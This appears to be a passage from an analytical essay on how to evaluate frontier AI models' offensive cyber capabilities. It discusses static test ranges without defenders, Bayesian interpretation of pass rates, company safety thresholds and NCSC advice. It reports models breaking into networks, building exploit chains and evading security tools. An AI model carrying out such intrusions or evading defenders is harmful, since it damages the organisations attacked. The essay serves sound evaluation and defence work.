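The NCSC did not wait for a better match. On 1 December 2026, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, it told organisations to reassess their risk. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that the progress of the leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies, the agency considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. Its advice, in order of priority, was to:

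- remove internet access from every system that does not need it, and make sure that someone can maintain, monitor, isolate and recover the rest;
- replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, update or monitor, and assume until then that an intruder may already be inside;
- use passkeys (which replace passwords) or a second form of identification, test backups, practise responding to an incident, and remove unsupported software.

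The NCSC acknowledges that little of this advice is new. Most of it suits organisations without a security team, because a server that is off the internet stays out of attackers' reach even when nobody is monitoring it. The advice would also be sensible if the true success rate were half the static score.

The agency also wants continuous monitoring and security updates within hours, which is much harder for a small business. Installing updates immediately leaves no time to test them, and CrowdStrike's faulty update showed what can go wrong. Automatic updates are probably still safer for a small firm that has nobody to test them.

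Overstating the danger can do harm even here. A charity alarmed by a headline about a five-hour break-in might spend its small budget on a monitoring product whose alerts nobody will read, instead of replacing an old server.

### Passing and failing as evidence

All four decisions depend partly on whether a model could beat a defended network, and how useful a static range is for judging that has changed. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model could beat a range defended by a good security team, and runs the model on the same range without the team.

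A model able to beat the defended version would almost certainly beat the undefended one, say 98 percent of the time. A model unable to beat the defended version might still pass. Among earlier models, suppose that 30 percent of those would have passed. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives:

chance that it could beat the defended range = (0.2 × 0.98) ÷ (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.30) = 0.45

Now suppose that among today's leading models, 95 percent of those unable to beat the defended range would pass the undefended one.

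| | Earlier models | Today's leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance before the test | 20% | 20% |
| Chance after a pass | 45% | 20.5% |
| Chance after a failure | 0.7% | 9% |

A failure used to be very informative, because it cut the chance from 20 percent to less than 1. A pass was always weaker evidence, and now it hardly changes the estimate at all, because nearly every leading model passes whether or not it could beat defenders. Even a failure means less than it did, since a leading model that fails may just have run out of tokens. (In practice the evaluator would start above 20 percent for a stronger model, but the reason would be other evidence.)

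A test with defenders would be much more useful. If 80 percent of the models able to beat good defenders passed it and only 10 percent of the others did, a pass would raise the chance that a model has this ability from 20 to 67 percent.

The calculation applies to a single network with and without defenders, and a model that fails on one network may still succeed on another. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, a hardened static range, but it was among the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July. Its failure on the range was therefore not proof that it was safe.

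Zero Energy still distinguishes the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but its success rate no longer distinguishes the Astra models from each other. The newer Astra model was much faster and cheaper, though, and speed matters against real defenders because it leaves them less time to respond. Testers can therefore still learn something from a range after the best models have beaten it, but not whether the faster model would set off more alerts.

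### Company thresholds and the "Critical" rating

AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards. Leaving defenders out of a test matters more for some cyber thresholds than for others, depending on their wording.

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. In its 2025 framework, the High level covers models that remove bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of end-to-end attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

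Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, had one threshold for automating opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security and another for enabling an amateur to carry out severe attacks. The September 2025 version replaced both with a single threshold for models that help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy set no formal cyber threshold. It listed the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks as something to investigate further, and gave hard-to-detect intrusions as an example. Both companies revise these policies often, so the 2025 wording may no longer apply.

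| Wording | Refers to hardened targets | Refers to low-skilled attackers or scale | Says how to allow for missing defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI, High (2025) | Yes, "reasonably" hardened | Scale | No |
| Google DeepMind (2024) | No, limited security | Amateurs | No |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | No | Scale of harm | No |
| Anthropic (2025) | No | No | No, but mentions detection |

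A static range was a fair test of Google DeepMind's 2024 threshold for automated attacks, because organisations with limited security often have nobody monitoring for attacks. It is a poorer test of the 2025 wording, which depends on total harm, and therefore on how many attacks are attempted and how much damage each successful one does.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused the internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. In November, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

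Most of the evidence that OpenAI published in September concerned its first condition. Working with experts, Astra built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when its hardened browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. Leaving out defenders hardly affects this evidence, because an attacker can look for browser flaws on their own computer, where no security team is watching, and risks detection only when using the exploit on someone else.

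Zero Energy is relevant to the second condition. AISI says its results show that the Astra models can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal, as Thesis9 reports. That reading is reasonable if "hardened" describes how a network is set up, although the condition refers to "targets" and Zero Energy is only one network. If "hardened" also implies a team that responds, the results can't show that a model meets the condition. AISI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, not the newer GPT-6.2 Sol, so its results don't directly support the newer model's rating.

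Irregular, which worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, was more cautious. It found that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of the browser and the operating system. The two companies may define hardening differently, and a model may achieve more when experts guide it towards one target than it does in a standard set of tests.

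Either condition is enough for a Critical rating, so doubts about Zero Energy alone would not overturn that rating. OpenAI restricted its work when it could not rule the rating out, so it in effect acted on the high end of its estimate. Its framework has no rule for choosing between the high and low ends when a test has no defenders.

### Disagreement over which error is larger

AISI limits its claims to what its tests can support, so it does not say whether Mythos Preview could beat a well-defended system, or claim that defenders would have stopped it. RAND's researchers want tests with active defenders, but warn that these are far more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A company could therefore get a reassuring score by hiring an exceptionally good team of defenders.

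The NCSC accepts that the danger to well-defended networks is uncertain but still wants organisations to act now. Martin reports that on 3 November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents". Three weeks later the agency reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, which gives some support to its decision to warn early.

David Slater, a co-founder of the AI security company Armadin, thinks testers cover only the most basic abilities and are "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. He wants tests to use longer attacks in realistic environments and to record the effort and cost they take.

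Slater's experience also suggests that tests understate what attackers could do. Armadin's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, using extra training and human expertise that ordinary evaluations leave out. AISI likewise describes Zero Energy as a lower bound on what the models can do.

Irregular's results are the best recent evidence for worrying more about inflated estimates. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and averaged 59 percent success on multi-stage attack scenarios, compared with Sol's 27 percent. But on tasks that tested evasion of security tools, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol 51 percent. If attackers' other skills improve while evasion does not, scores on tests without defenders will rise faster than success against defended networks, and leaving out defenders will inflate estimates more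 than before.

But that evidence is thin. The evasion tasks were part of a set of only 22 challenges, which also covered two other skills. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent on those two skills and never solved two of the 22 challenges, so both unsolved challenges must have tested evasion. A few very hard tasks could have held the evasion average down while the model improved in ways the set could not measure.

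Many of these organisations have something to sell. Armadin offers continuous AI red teaming, and Irregular works for the companies whose models it tests. SpecterOps (2026), which built Zero Energy with AISI, advertises its ranges as places where "AI limitations become measurable", and it gains if buyers decide that simpler tests are inadequate. An AI model beat Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, which weakens that slogan but helps to sell a harder range. Alias Robotics has the opposite interest, because it sells automated defence and says that only a defence operating at machine speed can stop an attack at machine speed.

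OpenAI's interests are mixed. A Critical rating advertises a powerful model, but OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while strengthening safeguards. AISI and the NCSC have no products to sell, but a public agency probably gets more blame for a late warning than for an early one.

Commercial interest is a reason to check a claim, and some of these claims hold up when checked. Alias Robotics profits when people believe that defenders matter, but its researchers published the runs in which their defender failed. The general complaint that current tests are inadequate deserves more suspicion, because nearly every company that makes it would be paid to build the new tests.

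### The cost of each mistake

If a company overestimates the danger, the main harm is that defensive work goes undone. Many organisations could use AI to search their own code for weaknesses, as the nine UK public bodies did, and each month without a capable model leaves flaws that an attacker may find later. Excessive warnings also do harm, because a manager who has acted on several false alarms may ignore the next one.

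If the company underestimates the danger, more organisations suffer breaches, and some of the damage is permanent, such as the loss of privacy when medical records are stolen.

This difference favours starting with tight restrictions on a hosted model, because a company can widen access later but can't undo attacks. The argument works only if the company does widen access, since a restriction with no review date can keep the model from defenders long after attackers have found an open-weight alternative.

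The same reasoning supports advising small organisations early. Disconnecting an unused server takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so waiting for a precise value of d before recommending it would do more harm than the recommendation could.

### Reporting a range of estimates

A single score forces everyone to use the same number for different decisions. Testers could report how the result changes with the defence. With a static score of 0.9 and 40 detectable actions, the formula gives:

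| Chance that each detectable action leads to effective intervention | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% (nobody responds) | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.60 |
| 3% | 0.27 |
| 10% | 0.01 |

Although the range from 0.01 to 0.90 is wide, each reader needs only part of it. An adviser to small charities can use the top row. A bank can hire a red team to estimate how often its own staff intervene, then use the row that matches that estimate.

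Results for the same model already vary widely between tests. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent on Irregular's simulated network attacks but solved only 38 percent of the challenges on real software and hardware, and none in the hardest category. A press release could truthfully quote any of these figures. Irregular's difficulty labels should also be read with care, since the model did better on challenges labelled Hard (39 percent) than Medium (30 percent).

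The lower rows of the range would rest on assumed values of d until someone measures d with human defenders. A table can make those guesses look like measurements, so testers should mark which rows come from actual runs.

A company that wants to release a model could also pick the lowest row, and a vendor that wants to sell protection could pick the highest. A company could prevent this in its own release decisions by stating in its framework, before it tests the model, which row it will use.
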